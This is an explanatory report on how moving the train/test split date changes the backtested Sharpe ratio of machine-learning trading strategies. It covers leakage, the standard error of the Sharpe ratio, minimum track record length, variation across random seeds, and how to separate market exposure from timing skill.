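# How the choice of train/test split dates changes the backtested Sharpe ratio of machine-learning trading strategies

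## Backtests, Sharpe ratios and chronological splits

A machine-learning trading strategy uses a statistical model, trained on past market data, to forecast how an asset's price will move, and a trading rule to turn each forecast into a decision to buy, sell or stay out. Developers usually judge such a strategy by a backtest, which simulates its trades on past market data. They fit the model on data up to one date, called the split date, and simulate trades on the data after it. They then summarize the results with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

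Moving that date can reverse the verdict. Take one model, one price history that runs from 2010 to the end of 2025, and two split dates a year apart. With the split at the end of 2021, the simulated strategy loses 30% relative to cash in 2022 and then gains 8%, 10% and 6% in the next three years. That averages −1.5% a year, and if the returns have a standard deviation of 16% a year, the Sharpe ratio is −0.09. With the split at the end of 2022, the bad year falls into the training data. The average rises to 8% a year, and the same standard deviation gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.50. Someone who saw only the first backtest would drop the strategy, and someone who saw only the second might fund it. (The figures are made up. They also assume that the extra year of training data leaves the trades of 2023 to 2025 unchanged, which is rarely true of a real model.)

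Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, distinguish in-sample performance, simulated on the data used to design the strategy, from out-of-sample performance, simulated on data not used in the design. The split date separates the two, but the result still depends on the period tested. The course chapter *Backtesting and Validation* lists a rule, a history and a performance measure as the ingredients of any backtest, and notes that a different window of history changes every resulting number. The textbook chapter *The Dangers of Backtesting* says a backtest is not an experiment, because nobody can rerun the history under other conditions.

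### From forecast to position

A strategy's position is its holding in the asset. A long position is a purchase and gains when the price rises. A short position is a sale of borrowed shares that the trader must later buy back, so it gains when the price falls. A flat strategy holds only cash. Exposure is the share of capital invested in the asset at a given time. It is 1 when the strategy is fully long, 0.5 when half the money is invested, 0 when flat, and −1 when fully short.

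The model's output has to be converted into a position between −1 (fully short) and 1 (fully long). Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe simple conversions. If the model forecasts the return, the strategy goes fully long on a positive forecast and fully short on a negative one. If the model estimates the probability of a rise, the strategy goes fully long above 0.5 and fully short below it. Lim, Zohren and Roberts also train networks that output a position directly, without a forecast.

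Many strategies never go short. *CoLAS* (2026), a trading system for single assets, holds cash when the forecast is zero or below and puts 99% of the portfolio into the asset when it is positive, keeping 1% as a buffer. Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, move all the money between a stock index and the risk-free asset each month, according to the sign of the forecast. Other designs allow long, short and flat positions. *From Prediction to Action* (2026), for example, codes its signals as 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for no trade. The rule for converting forecasts into positions also affects returns. When the model correctly forecasts a fall, a long-or-flat strategy earns the interest on cash, while a long-or-short strategy earns the size of the fall.

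### From position to daily return

Write $w_{t-1}$ for the exposure at yesterday's close, $r_t$ for the asset's return today, $c_t$ for today's return on cash, and $k$ for the cost of trading an amount equal to the whole portfolio. The strategy's return today is then approximately

$$R_t = w_{t-1}\,r_t + (1-w_{t-1})\,c_t - k\,|w_t - w_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the gain or loss on the position, the second is the interest on money outside the asset, and the third is the cost of changing the position at today's close. *E-TRENDS* (Buchanan and Benhamou, 2026) omits the interest term. *QuantCortex* (Chan and Lee, 2026), a framework for auditing backtests, credits idle cash with the return of a fund that holds US Treasury securities. For a short position, the formula also pays interest on the sale proceeds, which is generous because in practice a short seller pays to borrow the shares.

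The excess return is the strategy's return minus the return on cash. Subtracting $c_t$ from the formula leaves

$$e_t = w_{t-1}\,(r_t - c_t) - k\,|w_t - w_{t-1}|.$$

A day with no position and no trades therefore has an excess return of zero. If a backtest credits no interest on idle cash but still subtracts the cash return, every such day counts as a small loss.

Here are four days of a strategy that starts out long, with cash earning 0.01% a day and a trading cost of 0.05%:

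| Day | Exposure at previous close | Asset return | Exposure after today's close | Trading cost | Strategy return | Excess return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.00% | 1 | 0 | +1.00% | +0.99% |
| 2 | 1 | −0.60% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.65% | −0.66% |
| 3 | 0 | +0.80% | −1 | 0.05% | −0.04% | −0.05% |
| 4 | −1 | −0.50% | 1 | 0.10% | +0.42% | +0.41% |

On day 4 the strategy swings from fully short to fully long, so it trades twice its capital and pays double. If trading an amount equal to the whole portfolio costs 0.10%, a strategy that reverses between long and short once a week pays about 10% of its capital a year. Cost assumptions differ between studies. Buchanan and Benhamou charge 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on the change in position, Brou and Luger charge 10 basis points of the portfolio at each switch, and Chan and Lee charge 13 basis points on purchases plus sales,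 so moving everything from one fund to another costs 26 basis points.

The subscript on $w_{t-1}$ matters because a model that uses Monday's closing price cannot earn Monday's return, which is already over when the model produces its forecast. *CoLAS* buys at Monday's close and earns Tuesday's return. Chan and Lee are stricter and execute at the next close, on Tuesday, so the new holdings begin to earn on Wednesday. A single misplaced index in the code can wrongly credit the decision with Monday's return.

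### The Sharpe ratio and its annual scale

William Sharpe proposed the ratio in 1966 as a measure of reward against variability, as Gundersen (2022) recounts in *The Sharpe Ratio*. From the daily excess returns of a test period, the annualised version is

$$SR = \sqrt{252}\;\frac{\text{mean}(e_t)}{\text{sd}(e_t)},$$

where 252 is the approximate number of trading days in a year. Suppose a strategy's excess return averages 0.04% a day with a standard deviation of 0.8%. The daily ratio is 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05. Multiplied by the square root of 252, about 15.9, it becomes 0.79.

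The square root comes from the way returns accumulate. Over 252 days, the average total excess return, ignoring compounding, is 252 times the daily average. If daily returns are independent, their variance also grows 252 times, but the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 252, or about 15.9 times. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by the standard deviation, so it also grows about 15.9 times. This scaling fails when returns on neighbouring days are correlated, which is why Chan and Lee treat the annualised figure as a description of the sample. Sharpe ratios are also comparable only on the same time scale. A monthly ratio of 0.2 and an annual ratio of 0.69 describe the same performance, because annualising a monthly ratio multiplies it by the square root of 12.

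The sign of the Sharpe ratio depends only on the average excess return. A strategy that gains 3% in a year when cash pays 4% has a negative ratio even though it made money. Halving every position halves trading costs, the average excess return and the standard deviation of excess returns, so the ratio does not change. Any backtested ratio is an estimate from a limited number of days, and chance alone can change it substantially when the test period is short.

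### Training, validation and test windows

The simplest split uses one date, but most machine-learning studies use two, because a developer has to choose among models as well as fit them. The developer fits each model's parameters on the training window, then compares the fitted models on the validation window and picks one. These models may differ in their number of layers, their learning rate or the length of price history they take as input. The developer then measures the chosen model's performance on the test window.

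The validation window can also determine when training stops. Lim and colleagues fit their networks on the first 90% of each block of training data and hold back the most recent 10%. They stop training when the error on the held-back data has not improved for 25 passes through the training data, and they use the same held-back data to choose among 50 random settings. Validation data therefore shape the final model even though no parameter is fitted to them directly. Test data shape the strategy in the same way, and lose their purpose, if the developer looks at the result, adjusts the strategy and runs the test again. *The Dangers of Backtesting* warns that the test data then become part of the training data.

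A dated example comes from *DPAL* (2026), a study of forecasting models for financial series. One of its datasets has 3,428 daily returns, divided in the proportions 7:1:2:

| Window | From | To | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21 May 2012 | 29 November 2021 | 2,399 |
| Validation | 30 November 2021 | 13 April 2023 | 344 |
| Test | 14 April 2023 | 31 December 2025 | 685 |

The test starts on 14 April 2023 because a fifth of the data is used for testing, not because of anything that happened in the market that day. Buchanan and Benhamou use a 70%/15%/15% split, as does *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026). On the *DPAL* series, that split would leave 514 test days and start the test about eight months later, near the end of 2023. Both conventions are respectable, and a developer could adopt either without considering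 which months it adds to or removes from the test period.

No train/test proportion is best for every purpose. *Asset allocation using a Markov process of clustered efficient frontier coefficients states* (2026) describes the trade-off behind its start dates, which is that an early split leaves the model too little data to learn from and a late one leaves too little to measure performance.

### Why the split follows the calendar

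In many other uses of machine learning, developers shuffle the data and pick test cases at random. This does no harm when the data are photographs of unrelated objects. But market data are ordered in time, so shuffling them causes leakage, which means that the model or a trading decision uses information nobody would have had at the time.

A model might use the average return over the past 20 days to predict the return over the next five. Monday's and Tuesday's inputs then share 19 of their 20 daily returns, and their targets share four of five. If Tuesday is in the test set while Monday and Wednesday are in the training set, the training set contains two near-copies of the Tuesday case, including their targets. When 80% of days are randomly assigned to training, about 64% of test days have both neighbours in the training set, and 96% have at least one. *bioLeak* (2026), which deals with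 leakage in biomedical data, explains that near-duplicates make test cases artificially easy to predict. A flexible model can then score well by recalling the neighbouring days, which doesn't help in live trading because the following day's data is not yet available for training.

Shuffling also puts future data into the training set on a larger scale. A model trained on days before and after a market crash has information about the recovery when it "forecasts" the days in between. A chronological split prevents this by placing every training day before every test day. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.TimeSeriesSplit*, a standard Python tool for such splits, that order is required and shuffling is inappropriate.

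A chronological split is necessary but does not prevent every leak. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) points out that two backtests with the same split can still use different information at the time of each trade. Rescaling is a common source of leaks. Many models need inputs with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and a developer who computes those two statistics from the whole history leaks information about the test years' volatility into training. *DPAL* computes them from the training window alone. It also uses the 60 observations before the test window as input for the first test forecasts, which is legitimate because a trader on that date would have had them. Targets can also leak information across the boundary, since a five-day target on the last training day is calculated entirely from returns in the period that follows.

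### What changes when the split date moves

A clean chronological split still leaves the date open, and a different date changes four things:

1. The test window covers different days, so the strategy earns its returns in a different market.
2. The training data gain or lose observations, so the same learning procedure produces a different fitted model.
3. The validation window usually shifts as well, so a different candidate may come out ahead and go on to the test.
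4. The researcher gets an opportunity to choose, since anyone who has computed the result for several dates can report the most flattering one.

In the example of the two split dates, only the test window affected the Sharpe ratio, because the trades from 2023 on were assumed to stay the same. In a real backtest, the first three changes happen together, and comparing a single pair of Sharpe ratios cannot separate their effects. Repeating the split at successive dates, as in walk-forward testing, gives more results to compare.

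Markets differ between windows partly because they pass through regimes, which are periods that differ in returns, volatility or the relation between signals and returns. To separate the strategy's contribution from the market's, researchers compare the strategy with the always-long benchmark, also called buy-and-hold, which is the result of holding the asset throughout the test window with an exposure of 1.

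## How much the Sharpe ratio varies by chance in a short test period

Suppose the market never changed regime, the model stayed the same, and every day's excess return came from the same distribution. The strategy's true Sharpe ratio would be the average of that distribution divided by its standard deviation. Backtests from different split dates would still give different Sharpe ratios, because some periods contain more good days than others. *The Dangers of Backtesting* illustrates this with a trader who travels back in time and lives through the test period again. The trader might get a different Sharpe ratio the second time, because the random draws would differ.

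It is easy to calculate how much the Sharpe ratio would differ between two split dates by chance, and the gap in a real backtest can be compared with that amount. If chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the observed one, the gap is weak evidence that the market or the model changed.

### The standard error

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have across many samples of the same size. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived it for the Sharpe ratio. Write $\zeta$ for the true ratio per period, for example per day, and $n$ for the number of periods. If returns are independent and follow a normal distribution, the standard error is about

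$$\text{se} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta^2/2}{n}}.$$

The 1 comes from error in the estimated average return, and $\zeta^2/2$ comes from error in the estimated standard deviation. For daily returns the second term hardly matters. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) puts the highest realistic daily ratio at around 0.16, or about 2.5 a year, and even there the term adds only 0.6% to the standard error. Without it, the standard error of the daily ratio is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{252}$ to annualise gives $\sqrt{252/n}$, so for a test of $y$ years

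$$\text{se}_{\text{annual}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}.$$

| Test window | Standard error | 95% margin | Chance of a negative result if the true ratio is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trading days | 3.4 | ±6.6 | 44% |
| Six months | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 36% |
| One year | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 31% |
| Two years | 0.71 | ±1.4 | 24% |
| Five years | 0.45 | ±0.88 | 13% |
| Ten years | 0.32 | ±0.62 | 6% |

The median test window in papers on trading with language models is one year. A Sharpe ratio of 1.0 measured over one year is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from −1 to 3.

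Recording returns more often barely improves the precision of the estimated Sharpe ratio. Daily data contain 21 times as many returns as monthly data, but the ratio per return is smaller by a factor of about the square root of 21, and the two effects nearly cancel. Daily data do reduce a small bias. Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, calculates that a ratio estimated from 12 monthly returns is almost 8% too large on average. With a year of daily returns, the same formula gives about 0.3%.

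The rule agrees well with a bootstrap estimate in *SBBTS* (2026), a study of synthetic market data. *SBBTS* tested a trading model on 420 returns, then repeatedly drew new samples from those returns and recomputed the Sharpe ratio in each. The 95% interval ran from 0.28 to 3.32, a margin of 1.52 on either side of its centre. If the returns are daily, the rule gives the same margin, 1.96 × √(252/420) = 1.52. When synthetic data was added to the training set, the interval was 0.58 to 3.34. *SBBTS* did not call the improvement significant because the two intervals overlapped so much.

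When two strategies trade on the same days, they share much of the chance variation in their returns, so comparing their separate confidence intervals overstates the uncertainty about the difference between their Sharpe ratios. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) removes the shared variation by drawing the same days for every portfolio in each bootstrap sample and then calculating the differences. Even with twenty years of data, it could not distinguish the Sharpe ratio of its best portfolio from that of a fixed 50/30/20 mix. The best portfolio had the highest Sharpe ratio over the full period but in only two of the four subperiods.

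### Moving the split while the trades stay the same

When a developer moves the split to a later date and keeps the end of the data where it was, the new test window lies inside the old one. Call the length of the old window $L$ years and the length of the new one $S$ years. The move removes the first $L-S$ years from the test. If volatility is constant and the strategy makes the same trades on the remaining days, the ratio for the long window is a weighted average of the ratio for the removed years and the ratio for the short window:

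$$SR_L \approx \frac{L-S}{L}\,SR_{\text{removed}} + \frac{S}{L}\,SR_S.$$

Subtracting $SR_S$ from both sides gives the change:

$$SR_L - SR_S \approx \frac{L-S}{L}\,\left(SR_{\text{removed}} - SR_S\right).$$

The two ratios in brackets share no days, so their errors are independent, with variances of $1/(L-S)$ and $1/S$. Adding the variances and multiplying by the square of the fraction in front leaves

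$$\text{Var}(SR_L - SR_S) \approx \frac{1}{S} - \frac{1}{L}.$$

Shortening a test from five years to two of those years changes the annualized Sharpe ratio by a random amount with a variance of about 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3, or a standard deviation of about 0.55. A shift of 0.5 is therefore ordinary even when neither the market nor the strategy has changed.

In the example at the start of the report, the strategy lost 30% in 2022 with a standard deviation of 16%, a Sharpe ratio of −1.875, and had a ratio of 0.50 over the three later years. Dropping 2022 from the four-year test raises the ratio by a quarter of the difference between these two figures, or 0.59. When a four-year test is shortened to three years, the change in the ratio due to chance has a standard deviation of 0.29. A change of 0.59 is about two standard deviations, and chance would produce one this large roughly one time in 25.

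The two results are also correlated, because they share the days in the short window. The correlation is $\sqrt{S/L}$ for both the Sharpe ratio and the t-statistic, the usual test statistic for whether an average differs from zero. As Pav points out, the t-statistic is a rescaled Sharpe ratio, equal to the annualised ratio times the square root of the number of years.

| Old test window | New test window | Standard deviation of the change | Correlation of the two results |
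|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 years | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 5 years | 3 years | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 5 years | 2 years | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 5 years | 1 year | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If a strategy does well over five years, a good result from a second split date that tests only the last four adds little evidence, because the two results are correlated: four-fifths of the days are the same. Overlapping tests can still disagree, however. With a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a five-year test and the two-year test inside it give ratios of opposite sign about one time in five. In a short test, even a small change in the split date matters. When one month is cut from a two-year window, the resulting change in the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.15.

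When two test windows have no days in common, the variances of their Sharpe ratios add, so the difference between two one-year tests of the same strategy has a standard deviation of 1.41. For example, *SBBTS* reports 95% intervals for its model's Sharpe ratio of −1.73 to 1.28 on the validation data and 0.28 to 3.32 on the test data. The centres are about −0.2 and 1.8. With 420 daily returns in each window, this gap of 2.0 is less than two standard deviations, even though the first result looks like a failed strategy and the second like an excellent one.

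Retraining the model usually changes some of the trades on the shared days, which adds another source of variation.

### Skewness, fat tails and autocorrelation

Real returns are not normal. Skewness measures whether extreme returns lie mostly on one side: it is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Pav gives a correction by Mertens for both. With $\gamma_3$ for skewness and $\gamma_4$ for kurtosis,

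$$\text{se} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma_3\,\zeta+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,\zeta^2}{n}}.$$

Negative skewness and fat tails both increase the standard error when the Sharpe ratio is positive. For daily returns the effect is often small, because the daily ratio $\zeta$ is small. Pav's data on the S&P 500 index from 1970 to 2012 have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of about 29. At a daily ratio of 0.05, these increase the standard error by only 3%.

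Skewness and kurtosis can raise the standard error of a Sharpe ratio calculated from monthly returns. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) describes a fund with 24 monthly returns, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.458, or 1.59 annualized. The standard error of the monthly ratio is 0.22 if returns are assumed to be normal and 0.34 after correcting for skewness and kurtosis.

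Pav simulated three years of daily returns to see how much these departures matter, using a test that should wrongly reject a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 in 5% of cases. With returns drawn from S&P 500 data, the test wrongly rejected it 5.7% of the time. Moderately fat tails without skewness made almost no difference, but a skewness of −8.5 raised the error rate to 14%. Mertens' correction reduced that to 7.3%.

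The correction can only use the skewness that appears in the data. Pav's example is a fund that secretly writes insurance policies and has had no claims for five years. Its returns look steady and its measured skewness is harmless, but its true average return may be negative. The result for a strategy like this can depend entirely on whether the split date puts the rare large loss in the test period.

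Autocorrelation is correlation between one period's return and the next. When gains tend to follow gains, each new return adds less information. If the correlation between neighbouring returns is $\rho$, Pav multiplies the standard error of a ratio near zero by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.2$ the factor is 1.22, so three years of data estimate the Sharpe ratio about as precisely as two years of independent returns. Negative autocorrelation narrows the error. Autocorrelation also distorts the annualised ratio. Lo found that autocorrelation could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for it could change the ranking of funds.

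Until recently the corrections for shape and for autocorrelation were hard to combine. López de Prado's slides say that Mertens' formula already covers autocorrelated returns, but López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, derive a new approximation for returns that are both non-normal and autocorrelated. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a set of code notes on the work, gives it as

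$$\text{se} \approx \sqrt{\frac{a-b\,\gamma_3\,\zeta+c\,\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,\zeta^2}{n}},$$

where $a=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, $b=\frac{1+\rho+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$ and $c=\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$. With no autocorrelation, all three equal 1 and Mertens' formula returns. For the fund with 24 monthly returns, an autocorrelation of 0.2 raises the standard error to 0.38, which is 77% above the figure for independent normal returns.

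Volatility also clusters, with turbulent days tending to follow turbulent days. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error for the Sharpe ratio in this case. It also shows that the standard error shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate only if averages of squared returns converge at that same rate.

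A researcher who distrusts these formulas can use a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive days and so keeps most of the short-term dependence. Because it only reuses days from the test period, it can't include a crash if none happened in that period. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of quantum layers in models that rank stocks, uses blocks of 10 days on average, and *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* uses 21.

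### How long a test needs to be

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio turns an observed ratio and its standard error into a probability. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, proposed it together with a formula for the track record a strategy needs. For an observed ratio $\hat\zeta$ and a benchmark ratio $\zeta^*$, both per period, it is

$$PSR(\zeta^*) = \Phi\left(\frac{(\hat\zeta-\zeta^*)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,\hat\zeta+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,\hat\zeta^2}}\right),$$

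where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An annual ratio of 0.8 over two years of roughly normal daily returns gives about 87% against a benchmark of zero. The same ratio over five years gives 96%. With the usual threshold of 95%, the strategy fails the shorter test and passes the longer one.

The choice of formula can matter as much. López de Prado's fund with 24 monthly returns scores 98.2% if its returns are treated as normal and 91.3% after correcting for skewness and kurtosis. The 2026 method gives 96.6%, even after assuming an autocorrelation of 0.2. It calculates the standard error at the benchmark Sharpe ratio instead of the observed one, so the skewness and kurtosis terms disappear when the benchmark is zero. Using the benchmark ratio is the logical way to test whether luck could explain the result, but the normal approximation is doubtful with only 24 very skewed returns.

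A score of 95% means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the benchmark would do this well only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of having skill. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list confusing these two probabilities among five common errors. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 strategies, of which 100 are genuine, and the test detects 59% of the genuine ones. Then 59 genuine strategies pass, but so do 45 (5%) of the 900 worthless ones, so 43% of the strategies that pass are worthless. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a measure of the same name that raises the benchmark when a researcher has tried many strategies.

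The minimum track record length answers the reverse question: how many periods does an observed ratio need to pass? Solving the formula for $n$ gives

$$n_{\min} = 1+\left(1-\gamma_3\,\hat\zeta+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,\hat\zeta^2\right)\left(\frac{z}{\hat\zeta-\zeta^*}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. For daily returns and a benchmark of zero, this is close to 2.7 years divided by the square of the annual ratio. López de Prado's table gives 2.71 years for an observed ratio of 1.0 and 10.83 years for 0.5.

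A true ratio of 1.0 is a harder case. After 2.7 years, the observed ratio is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it, so the strategy passes only half the time. Pav calculates that passing 80% of the time takes 6.2 years divided by the square of the true ratio:

| Annual ratio | Years needed if this is the observed ratio | Years needed to pass 80% of the time if this is the true ratio |
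|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.8 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Showing that the true Sharpe ratio is above a positive benchmark takes much more data than showing that it is above zero. With an observed ratio of 1.0, it takes nearly 11 years of data to place the true ratio above 0.5. Negative skewness and high kurtosis also lengthen the required period. With an observed ratio of 1.0 and normal monthly returns, it takes 2.9 years to show that the true ratio is above zero, but a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78 raise that to 3.6 years.

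A later split date shortens the test period, so a strategy needs a higher Sharpe ratio to be distinguished from chance. That threshold is about 0.74 in a five-year test, 1.16 in a two-year test and 2.3 in a six-month test.

### Why agreement between seeds is not enough

Many studies train the same model several times with different seeds, which are the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and report the spread of the results. That spread measures luck in training but not luck in the test window, because every run trades on the same days.

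Suppose a model trained with ten different random seeds gives Sharpe ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 in a one-year test. The runs hold similar positions, so a lucky year raises all ten ratios. The standard error from the short test window is still about 1.0, and training a hundred more models would not reduce it. *QuantCortex* states that its five runs use the same market observations, so their spread measures only variation among the runs.

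Suppose all ten models, trained with different seeds, lose money in one block of 125 trading days and make money in the next. A developer who tested them on only one block would see the same result from every seed, but whether it was a gain or a loss would depend on the block. The Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.4 over 125 days, and the difference between two such blocks has a standard deviation of 2.0, so this reversal could happen without any change in the market.

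The significance test in *F²Agent* (2026), a trading system that combines several kinds of data, addresses only training luck. On Apple shares, the system's annual return beat that of a Transformer, a standard neural network, by an average of 19.89 percentage points over three seeds. The p-value was 0.0149, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two methods were equally good. This supports the claim that further training runs would also favour *F²Agent* on the same test days, but it is little evidence about other days. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of image and video models, makes the same distinction. The standard deviation across its three seeds was below half a point on every task measured, but it warns against judging models by that spread because the choice of test items, which in a backtest are days, is the larger source of uncertainty.

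A large spread in Sharpe ratio between random seeds shows that a single run is a poor guide to the method. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), one comparison method had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another on the same test data. The paper's own full system scored 1.87 but was run with only one seed, so that score has an unknown error from the randomness of training on top of the error from the test window.

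Fixing the seed may not make training repeatable either. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained a portfolio model with 100 seeds and repeated some runs with the seed unchanged. Repeats of a single seed produced excess returns from −83% to +307% on the test data, covering 70% of the range across all 100 seeds. The seed fixes the random numbers but not the order of a graphics processor's arithmetic. Different orders give slightly different rounding, and the differences can compound over 1,200 training episodes. A developer who trains one model for each of two split dates could mistake this kind of gap for an effect of the dates.

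*Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO* (2025) averages each day's return over several training runs to reduce the noise from training, then applies a block bootstrap to the averaged series to measure the uncertainty from the particular days tested. The resulting interval describes a portfolio divided equally among the runs, which is usually steadier than any one of them, so it suits a developer who plans to trade the whole group. The interval still omits part of the uncertainty about the underlying signal, since Barendse and Cheng (2026) show in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* that errors in the model's forecasts can make conventional intervals unreliable.

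## Rising and falling test periods, and comparison with always holding the asset

Two test windows can also give different Sharpe ratios because the market rose in one and fell in the other. A strategy that is usually long tends to follow the market. Chan and Lee tested four trading rules, one of them a machine-learning model, on funds that track the stock markets of ten countries. All four earned less than cash in 2018 and 2022 and more than cash in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. A developer using a one-year test could have approved or rejected any of them depending on the year chosen.

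Other markets change direction too. Pollok and Robik (2026), in *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing*, measured the one-year Sharpe ratio of holding futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date) in each of six groups: stock indices, interest rates, currencies, energy, metals and crops. Between 2001 and 2024, the ratio changed sign repeatedly in every group.

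### Average exposure and timing

A simple identity separates what a strategy earns by holding the asset from what it earns by choosing when to hold it. Write $x_t = r_t - c_t$ for the asset's excess return on day $t$, and use bars for averages over the test window. Before trading costs, the strategy's average excess return is

$$\overline{w_{t-1}\,x_t} = \bar w\,\bar x + \text{cov}(w_{t-1},\,x_t).$$

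The product $\bar w\,\bar x$ is the average return that a constant position equal to the strategy's average exposure would have earned. The covariance is the timing return, which is positive when the strategy tends to hold more of the asset on days when the asset's return is higher. Only the timing return can reflect skill at forecasting the market's direction, though it may also reflect luck. The split date determines $\bar x$, the market's average return in the test window.

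Suppose a strategy is fully invested on half the days and in cash on the rest. The market's excess return averages 0.06% on the invested days and 0.02% on the others, or 0.04% overall. The strategy earns 0.03% a day, or about 7.6% a year, with 0.02% a day coming from average exposure and 0.01% from timing. If a different split date gives a test period in which the market's return is 0.06 percentage points lower every day, and the model separates better days from worse ones equally well, timing still adds 0.01% a day. But average exposure now loses 0.01% a day, so the strategy earns nothing.

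The measured timing return can also depend on the test window. For example, a strategy might stay in cash through a year in which the market loses 20% relative to cash, then stay fully invested through a year in which the market gains 20% relative to cash. Over both years the market's average return relative to cash is zero, so the strategy's average of 10% a year comes entirely from timing. If a later split date excludes the year in cash, the measured timing return is zero because exposure is constant throughout the test.

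*Where Do Alphas Come From?* (Lo, 2008) applies the same idea to portfolios of many securities, splitting expected return into a static part and a part that comes from the covariance of weights with returns. *Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (2026) uses that split to study a model that moves money among factors, which are portfolios built to capture sources of return that many stocks share. The model earned 7.05 percentage points a year more than the market. Average positions accounted for 4.97 of those points, so crediting the whole total to the model's forecasts would be a mistake. Timing accounted for the other 2.08, with a t-statistic of 3.00. In a simpler version that ignored the predictors, the timing return was indistinguishable from zero, as expected.

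### A model with no skill in two markets

In this example, a model picks its positions at random, with a 75% chance each day of being long and a 25% chance of holding cash. The market's daily volatility is 1%, or 15.87% a year, and there are no trading costs. The market earns 12% a year more than cash in one test window and 8% a year less than cash in another. The table shows the expected results of the random model, of always holding the asset, and of a constant 75% holding.

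| Market excess return | Strategy | Average excess return | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12% | Always long | +12% | 15.87% | 0.76 |
| +12% | Long on a random 75% of days | +9% | 13.75% | 0.65 |
| +12% | Constant 75% holding | +9% | 11.91% | 0.76 |
| −8% | Always long | −8% | 15.87% | −0.50 |
| −8% | Long on a random 75% of days | −6% | 13.75% | −0.44 |
| −8% | Constant 75% holding | −6% | 11.91% | −0.50 |

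The random model stays out of the market on a quarter of the days, so it earns three-quarters of the market's return with three-quarters of the variance. Its volatility is therefore the market's times the square root of 0.75, and its Sharpe ratio is about 0.87 times the market's, whether the market rises or falls.

The model has no skill, but its Sharpe ratio in the rising test window is a respectable 0.65. With a different split date, the ratio is −0.44 and the model looks like a failure. Always holding the asset over that second test period would have given −0.50, so the model also appears to beat the market.

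The constant 75% holding earns exactly the same average return as the random model in both windows, so the random model's smaller loss in the falling market came from holding less of the asset. In the falling window, the random model loses as much as the constant holding and takes more risk, yet its Sharpe ratio is higher because extra volatility brings a negative ratio closer to zero. When two strategies both have negative Sharpe ratios, the worse strategy can therefore have the higher ratio.

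The random model's results vary widely around these figures, depending on which days it happens to choose. Over a one-year window, even with the market's returns held fixed, the standard deviation is about 6.9 percentage points for its average return and about 0.5 for its Sharpe ratio. It makes money in the falling year about 19% of the time. Its Sharpe ratio is higher than that of always holding the asset about 42% of the time in the rising year and about 55% of the time in the falling year.

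### Benchmarks with the same exposure

Always-long is a useful benchmark because most investors could have bought the asset and done nothing. But comparing a strategy with it mixes the effects of timing and the amount invested. An exposure-matched benchmark separates the two by holding the strategy's average exposure throughout the test. The strategy's average return minus the benchmark's is the timing return, less the difference in trading costs. This benchmark is only a diagnostic tool, because investors could not have known the average exposure at the start.

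The exposure-matched benchmark is less useful for comparing Sharpe ratios. A constant 75% holding has the same ratio as a 100% holding, so the comparison makes the random model look too weak in the rising window and too strong in the falling one. A randomised-position benchmark avoids this. It repeatedly applies the strategy's own positions to the wrong dates and counts how often the resulting Sharpe ratio is at least as high as the real one. If the strategy has no timing skill, its real ratio should fall anywhere in the distribution of these results, whether the market is rising or falling.

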